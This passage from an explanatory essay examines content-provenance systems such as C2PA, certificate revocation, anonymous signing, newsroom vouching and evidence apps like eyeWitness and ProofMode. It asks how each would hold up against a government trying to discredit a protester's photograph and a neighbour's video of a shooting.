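Instead, C2PA prefers that the phone ask the issuer's server just before signing and put the signed answer in the manifest, which is known as stapling. Readers can then check the answer without contacting anyone. But the phone can't do this during an internet shutdown, and when it can, the issuer learns that the phone is about to sign something. A stapled answer also goes out of date, since it won't reflect a theft discovered a month later.

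C2PA lets later software add a newer answer to the file, so the newsroom could ask the issuer once, when it publishes the balcony photograph. The issuer would see the newsroom's address instead of the addresses of thousands of readers.

If an issuer provides no way to check whether a certificate has been revoked, a validator must treat the certificate as not revoked. If the issuer does provide a way but the validator gets no reply, the validator records that but doesn't reject the signature. A government could therefore block an issuer's status server on its own networks to keep readers in the country from learning that the certificate behind one of its fakes had been revoked.

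### The withdrawn Nikon certificate

Nikon announced in September 2025 that it would invalidate the certificates from its faulty signing service. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November 2025. In 2026 they tested the AI image his camera had signed on two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

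This was about the easiest case a validator could face, because the forger had announced the forgery, the manufacturer had confirmed the fault and the press had covered it. A fake that a state made quietly would get less attention. The second validator gave readers the right answer but no reason for it, and they might have drawn the same conclusion about a genuine picture that had only lost its timestamp.

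Golaszewski and colleagues want revocation checks to be compulsory and think C2PA chose the wrong method for them. C2PA's concern about privacy is a reason to avoid online queries. Revocation lists protect privacy much better, so a validator could use them to check every certificate without revealing what it was examining.

That argument is strong for cameras like Nikon's, which keep a certificate for a long time, because the list needs only one entry for each camera. It is weaker for one-use certificates, which need an entry for each picture. To use invented numbers, if Google had to withdraw trust from 100,000 phones that had each signed 2,000 pictures, the list would need 200 million entries, or about 8 GB at 40 bytes each. A rule that rejected every certificate issued between two dates would be shorter, but it would also reject pictures from phones that had nothing wrong with them.

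The press standards body IPTC has taken the opposite approach to the researchers in its scheme for news publishers. It requires certificate issuers to run an online status service and to revoke a certificate if the publisher reports that somebody has mishandled its key.

Making checks compulsory wouldn't settle how far back a revocation should reach. C2PA uses timestamps to limit which signatures a revocation covers, so if a photographer's key is stolen in June, the pictures signed in May stay valid. Nikon's fault had been there since the launch, so to catch every possible fake, the revocation had to cover everything the service had ever certified, including genuine photographs.

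### Shutting out a signer whom nobody can trace

Suppose one of a million phones that can sign anonymously is producing fakes. With one-use certificates, the issuer can revoke the certificate on each fake that turns up. But if the issuer has kept no records, as Google promises, it can't work out which other certificates went to the same phone. Keeping records would let it shut the phone out, but the police could use the same records to find the resident.

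Zero-knowledge proofs make revoked certificates harder to detect. A proof over an ordinary certificate hides the serial number, so a reader can't look it up on a revocation list or ask a server about it. If the issuer revoked the certificate after somebody made the proof, the reader couldn't tell.

C2PA has written that when a credential can't be revoked individually, it may have to remove the issuer's top certificate, as it would for a rogue issuer. In the example, doing this to shut out one dishonest phone would also take credentials away from 999,999 honest ones. A government could exploit this by making one phone sign an obvious fake, which could force C2PA to choose between tolerating a known forger and invalidating every genuine photograph of the shooting.

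Some designs avoid this choice by keeping a way to trace signers. The manager of an ordinary group signature scheme can identify who signed, and some part of Apple's system can apparently link a finished picture to the sensor that captured it.

A milder remedy is to screen phones whenever they ask for a new certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that C2PA sets a maximum assurance level for each product and that an issuer can give a device a certificate with a lower one. If a phone's hardware evidence showed out-of-date security patches, for example, the issuer could lower the level or refuse a certificate, without keeping a record of which phone had signed what. Readers would see a weaker credential without learning whose phone it was.

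Screening works only if the fault is visible in the evidence. Forgers who photograph a monitor with an unmodified phone would pass every time. Screening also would not revoke certificates the phone already had.

### Making a true photograph look fake

The government can also leave the cryptography alone and exploit how people read the results. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) calls this a "reversal" attack, which makes authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. The study, which Microsoft carried out in 2025, examined signed manifests, invisible watermarks and fingerprints of a picture's appearance. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Paquin, who compared the anonymous signing designs, is a co-author.

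In their first scenario, someone uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph, and the tool truthfully records that it modified the picture. If a platform shows viewers only a label such as "AI-modified", they may conclude that the event never happened. Supporters of the government could circulate a copy of the balcony photograph with a patch of sky changed by AI, and the label would be accurate.

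A newsroom could accidentally do the same damage to itself, for instance by removing the railing with an AI eraser instead of cropping it out. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it.

They suggest that validators show where the picture was edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original, so readers can judge whether a change matters. This would work well against the patch of sky. But the newsroom has to redact that thumbnail to protect the resident, so it would lose the simplest way to show that its own edits were harmless.

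In the second scenario, a forger removes the marks of AI origin from a picture and signs it with a stolen certificate as though a camera had taken it. A validator can warn readers only if someone has noticed and reported the theft. Young and colleagues therefore want C2PA to update its trust lists after every incident and to make sure that certificates reflect how secure a device is. These measures would do little against a state that got the signing key by secret order, since there would be no theft to report.

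In the third scenario, somebody changes the capture time in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata so that a current event looks old, and a poorly designed validator displays the false date. Validators can prevent this by ignoring unsigned metadata. That would not help if somebody replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed file, because validators accept the replacement.

Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from checking a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint to find out which are safe to show the public. Only 20 gave high confidence. In each of these, either the file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches the picture, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The researchers recommend that public tools consider showing only these results and leave weaker signals, such as a fingerprint match, to forensic investigators.

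The requirement for a matching hash also guards against an attack that C2PA describes. Someone could plant a false manifest in an online store so that searching by a genuine picture's watermark or fingerprint returns that manifest. A reader might then see the balcony photograph labeled as AI-generated. But the planted manifest would contain a different file's hash, so a tool that followed Microsoft's rule would not display it as a confident result.

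Young and colleagues conclude that phones and cameras that sign offline need secure hardware to support high-confidence results. They are more confident in signing on data-centre servers, largely because the administrators there are motivated to run the service properly and can be trusted to do so.

That view makes sense for a company worried about fraud by its users, but it is much less reassuring if the cloud company has to obey the government that ordered the shooting. A well-protected key in the resident's own phone may then be safer than one on a server, and it also works during an internet shutdown.

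A government with power over a certificate issuer could discredit genuine pictures by ordering the issuer to revoke the certificates of legitimate phones. A timestamp from before the revocation is supposed to keep a signature valid, but the person who took the picture may not have one. A government could also discredit genuine pictures by circulating crude forgeries. C2PA's security guidance warns that frequent fakes could wear down the public's patience until people abandon the technology, so a government might benefit even from forgeries that it expects someone to expose.

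### Using a missing credential as an argument

The government's easiest argument against a recording is that it has no credential. Officials could make this argument even about a signed recording, because C2PA doesn't prevent anyone from removing a manifest altogether. They could repost the balcony photograph without its manifest and claim that nobody had signed it. The newsroom could reply by directing people to the signed copy on its website. The neighbour has no signed copy of the video to show, because the phone that recorded it was too old.

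How much a missing credential should count against a recording depends on how many genuine recordings have one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a recording is genuine change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of genuine recordings without a credential ÷ share of fakes without a credential)

Suppose a viewer thinks the neighbour's video is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and suppose for simplicity that no fake has a credential. If 1% of genuine recordings have credentials, the lack of one lowers the chance that the video is genuine from 50% to 49.7%. If 90% have them, the chance falls to about 9%. The argument is very weak while credentials are rare, but it gets stronger as more cameras and phones adopt them.

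The neighbour's case would still depend on what share of genuine recordings by people in the same position have credentials, not on the 90%. Many of those people own old phones or have switched the feature off because they fear the police. If only 5% of genuine protest videos from the city had credentials, the chance would fall only to 48.7%. A government would naturally quote the figure for all recordings, and few viewers would think to ask for the narrower one.

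Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned media as credentials spread. They say this could do harm when, for example, ordinary citizens record human rights abuses. They also report a trend of people using AI detector results to dismiss genuine recordings, citing a January 2026 article by Mahsa Alimardani about Iran. People could use a missing credential in the same way, without needing a detector.

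A platform's software could make a similar mistake if it ranked videos partly by their credentials. The loss of trust that the World Privacy Forum warned of could then cause the neighbour's video to reach fewer people before anyone had argued about it.

Young and colleagues' rule of showing only high-confidence results doesn't solve this, because a reader who checks the neighbour's video would see nothing, just as they would for an unsigned fake. Young and colleagues suggest that validators might later state explicitly that they cannot assert a file's provenance, and they ask the industry to agree on how to display such cases and to teach the public what they mean. Readers could easily take that message as an accusation, so its wording would matter a great deal.

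## Organisations that vouch for a source they do not name

The neighbour's video has no device signature, but a newsroom can still publish it under its own name. An editor can ask how the neighbour came to film the shooting, compare the video with the resident's photograph, and tell readers that the newsroom has checked it. Journalists were protecting sources this way long before phones could sign recordings.

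A source whose name an organisation knows but withholds is confidential rather than anonymous. Crimestoppers' *What is the difference between anonymity and confidentiality?*, a page by a British charity that takes tips about crime, defines an anonymous caller as "unidentifiable, untraceable and unreachable". The charity deliberately doesn't record even a caller's gender or location. A confidential source gives their name to someone who promises to keep it secret. An editor who can reach the source can call back and ask what was happening outside the frame, but anyone who obtains the editor's notes can reach the source too.

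### Clearing the file and signing it again

For news organisations that use content credentials, IPTC (2026) recommends a technique it calls "clean slate stamping". For the balcony photograph, it would work roughly like this:

1. An editor checks the original, including the phone's manifest, and makes the crop.
2. At publication, software deletes every manifest in the file.
3. An approved signing tool writes a new manifest containing only what the newsroom is willing to vouch for, such as the city and the date.
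4. The newsroom signs an identity assertion with its own certificate, declaring that it stands behind the picture and the way it handled it.

IPTC presents this as a stopgap until more tools can redact manifests properly. This approach protects the resident better than redaction does, but readers can't see the evidence from the phone. The newsroom could keep the signed original to show a court or an outside expert, but the police would want that file too.

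The timing of a signature matters in a newsroom where a file passes through many programs. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026), a report on an industry meeting in Toronto, describes a framework that more than 20 media organisations helped to develop. The framework advises them to sign a file when they publish it, since later edits would overwrite an earlier signature. It also distinguishes between material from an organisation's own verified sources and material from the public, which staff must verify by hand. The balcony photograph would need that manual check even if its phone signature was perfect.

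Manual checks can fail. BBC News began attaching credentials that explain how its journalists had verified a picture or video, and it had to correct one of its examples. According to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, a social media user had added gunfire from an older, unrelated video to footage of an incident at a cemetery in Haiti. The BBC muted the passage and rewrote its commentary. If the phone that filmed the cemetery had signed the video, and the signature had reached the BBC, the signature would no longer have matched the video after the sound was added. The neighbour's video has no signature to check, so an editor would have to judge its gunfire by listening and comparing it with other recordings.

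### A list of real newsrooms

A forger can set up a website and call it a newsroom, so readers need a way to tell who is vouching. IPTC keeps a Verified News Publishers List for this purpose. The list started in September 2024 with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR, and IPTC has since added publishers including Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle and France Télévisions.

At the launch, publishers signed the whole manifest themselves. C2PA now reserves that signature for approved tools, so publishers sign the identity assertion instead. The Creator Assertions Working Group, which wrote the rules for identity assertions, requires every compliant validator to support IPTC's list.

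To join, a publisher must prove its identity to IPTC and hold a certificate from an approved authority. IPTC named five such authorities in its November 2026 policy. It does not accept a certificate that a software company uses to sign for several clients, because listing one would make every client a verified publisher. A certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, but fitting the signing system into the newsroom's work accounts for most of the expense.

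The IPTC's list confirms only the identity of publishers. The IPTC does not claim that they are truthful and will not revoke a certificate for editorial reasons (IPTC, 2024). This protects a newsroom whose coverage annoys a government, but a state broadcaster that published a staged photograph would apparently also keep its place. Readers therefore still have to know the publisher's reputation.

Joining is easiest for large, established organisations. Members of IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union have a quicker route, according to IPTC. Others must apply through a senior officer or someone the leadership has authorised, with documents proving that person's position or authorisation. The certificate authority must also confirm that the organisation is registered in a country the authority supports. Volunteers who secretly publish news from the capital may have no registration, and their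 leaders could not safely name themselves on a form. They would need a listed partner abroad to sign for them.

Even a newsroom that few people trust may benefit from signing pictures. Kaptur reports that Project Reynir, a Norwegian research project, tested content credentials on news consumers in three countries. Seeing provenance information increased their trust in both the picture and the outlet, especially for outlets they had trusted less. The participants were ordinary news consumers, so the result may not apply to committed supporters of a government that the picture is used to accuse.

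### An app that acts as the witness

Human rights groups have a different kind of intermediary. In 2015 the International Bar Association, a worldwide organisation of lawyers, launched eyeWitness to Atrocities, an Android camera app designed to produce recordings that courts would accept.

When a user takes a photo or records video or sound, the eyeWitness app saves the GPS position, the date and time, the phone's movement, and nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. It also computes a hash of the file. The recording goes into a hidden gallery that needs a passcode, and the user decides whether to upload it to a server that the legal information company LexisNexis runs for eyeWitness. The International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years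 of capturing evidence* (2025) explains that the system hashes the file again on arrival and compares the two hashes. From then on, it records everyone who opens the file and when, which lawyers call the chain of custody.

This data makes some lies much harder to tell. In November 2014, millions of people watched a video of a "Syrian hero boy" who seemed to run through gunfire to rescue a girl. Norwegian filmmakers had staged it with actors in Malta, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Civilians with smartphones combat war crimes* recounts. An app that recorded its position and nearby networks would have shown that the video was filmed in Malta, but it could not have detected a scene staged in Syria.

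Users can remain anonymous so that, as MediaShift (2016) puts it, "the app itself can act as the witness". The designers also planned for soldiers searching the phone. The Law Society of Ireland's *IBA-backed app helps document war crimes* (2021) reports that users can give the app an unrelated icon and quickly delete it and its contents. After an upload, the app strips the metadata from the copy that stays on the phone.

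But a file without a name can still identify someone. If the resident used eyeWitness on the balcony, the list of Wi-Fi networks might include the resident's own router. Each copy of the app is also registered, so eyeWitness may be able to tell that two anonymous uploads came from the same phone. In *Making Your Metadata Matter Part 2* (2020), Wendy Betts, who then ran eyeWitness, and its legal adviser, Vazquez Llorente, defend recording metadata because human rights defenders need it to authenticate footage for outsiders. The resident therefore has to trust eyeWitness with information that the public should never see.

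The app is closed source, so outsiders can't inspect the code to check how it treats this information. The directory entry *eyeWitness to Atrocities* describes the app as a tool for human rights organisations that work closely with the eyeWitness team, a description that doesn't really fit a bystander who starts filming after hearing shots.

Checking also takes a lot of work. By June 2025, users had made more than 85,000 recordings with the app, and reviewers had spent more than 55,000 hours on visual evidence, or nearly 40 minutes per recording if they looked at all of them. From this material, eyeWitness had prepared more than 104 dossiers for bodies such as the UN and the International Criminal Court.

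### ProofMode leaves the file with the witness

ProofMode, the app that grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project, has no central evidence store of that kind. The Guardian Project designed it to run in the background and add proof data to the photos and videos people already take. Users then decide whether to share the proof and with whom, such as a newsroom or a lawyer.

A *Proofmode* proof combines sensor data, a fingerprint of the phone's hardware, a digital signature and confirmations from outside notaries. The developers wanted an app that needs no setup, so there is no obvious point at which it would ask for a name. In the App Store listing, they call their approach "pseudonymous". If a phone always used the same signing key, its proofs could be linked to each other.

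The Guardian Project chose cryptography for identity and verification "but not encryption", so ProofMode itself does little to protect the proof data if police unlock the phone. Anyone can inspect its code, which is an advantage over eyeWitness. However, according to the App Store's 2024 privacy details, the iPhone version may collect location, content and identifiers without linking them to the user's identity, and the identifiers may be used to track people across other companies' apps and websites.

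Stanford's Starling Lab built ProofMode into a version of the encrypted messenger Signal so that members of the public could take pictures in the app and journalists could vet them. According to Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication*, this was the first test of ProofMode as a component of another app. The newsroom would still know which Signal contact had sent each picture.

### The mass graves of South Kivu

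A court in the Democratic Republic of Congo was the first to admit photographs taken with the eyeWitness app, according to Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*. The court, a military tribunal, tried two rebel militia commanders in 2018 for attacks on the villages of Lumenje and Kamananga in 2012. *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* reports 14 deaths in Lumenje and about 30 in Kamananga.

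According to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, one of the lawyers working on the case filmed mass graves in the villages during a fact-finding mission in July 2017, and the tribunal watched an extract. The judges could not visit the site for security reasons, but the footage showed them how large the graves were. They accepted the evidence and sentenced both men to life in prison.

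The case is a good test of the app's data but a poor test of anonymity, because the lawyer belonged to the legal team and the court could presumably have found out who had made the recording. WITNESS does not name the lawyer or report whether they testified. The video showed graves, filmed five years after the killings, so it could support the claim that many people had died there, but other evidence had to connect the deaths to the two commanders. In TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities*, Betts acknowledges that audiovisual material "cannot stand alone in a trial".

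In 2022, courts in Kharkiv, Ukraine, also used the app's recordings in four civil cases about compensation for damaged property and destroyed financial documents. The photographer's identity may matter less in a case about a bombed warehouse than in a murder trial, because judges mainly need to know when and where somebody photographed the damage.

### When nobody knows who filmed it

Investigators can sometimes verify a recording without any help from its maker. After a video of an execution spread online, Cameroon's government dismissed the claim that it showed a crime in Cameroon. *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019) describes how the BBC's Africa Eye team proved otherwise, forcing the government to accept the finding. The journalists matched hills in the background to satellite images, narrowed down the date by checking which buildings had been standing, and worked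 out the season from the shadows. The weapons and uniforms matched those of Cameroon's army, and a name spoken in the video led to a Facebook profile.

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations sets out a common method for such work. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it and published it with the UN's human rights office in 2020. Investigators who follow it analyse the source, the file and the content of publicly available material. If the source is unknown, they can still examine the file and the content, as the Africa Eye journalists did. The Protocol would cover the balcony photograph once it was public, but not the original that the resident sent in confidence.

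A court may want stronger proof than investigators do. Emma Irving, a specialist in international law at Leiden University, notes that an arrest warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe", whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. She says courts had used little evidence such as Facebook videos by 2019 because it is hard to authenticate to the higher standard. An anonymous recording may therefore help investigators open a case long before it can help a court decide one. At trial, the defence will also want to question whoever filmed it, and a newsroom's promise of secrecy would make that harder. Irving also worries that filming could become more dangerous in countries with weak courts as people learn how prosecutors use the footage.

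### Vouching compared with anonymous signing

Advocates of an intermediary believe that nothing else can work. Paul Reinitz, a consultant who used to work for Getty Images, writes: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." IPTC quotes him with approval. He argues that a creator should prove their identity to a trusted organisation, which then publicly signs the work.

That claim is too strong in general, since an anonymous proof of membership can show that a certified phone signed a file without revealing which phone. But Reinitz is right that such a proof can't establish who recorded the file or why, and an editor who talks to the resident can learn both. Reinitz's approach also works with current tools, whereas ordinary validators reject most anonymous signatures.

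Vouching also works when metadata is lost. If a platform strips the manifest from the balcony photograph, readers can still find the newsroom's article and ask the editors about the image. Vouching helps the neighbour too, because a newsroom can sign a video from a phone that cannot sign files. Such signatures may matter more in future, because IPTC hopes that missing C2PA metadata will one day be reason enough to doubt a file.

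Those who prefer anonymous signing, such as the news agency in Paquin's scenario, worry about what a court order or spyware could take from the intermediary. A single theft could expose every source in the archive. News organisations know this is a problem, and source protection was one of three questions on the programme at a meeting IPTC (2025) and its partners held for them in Bergen, Norway. A newsroom can reduce the danger by collecting less information about its sources, as Crimestoppers does, but then it can't call them back.

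Vouching also requires someone at the organisation to pay attention to the source. A resident who knows no journalist, speaks no foreign language or sends a clip on a night when thousands of others do the same may never get a reply. Anonymous signing needs nobody's agreement at the moment of capture, but it needs a phone that supports it. The neighbour has no contacts at a newsroom and a five-year-old phone that does not support signing.
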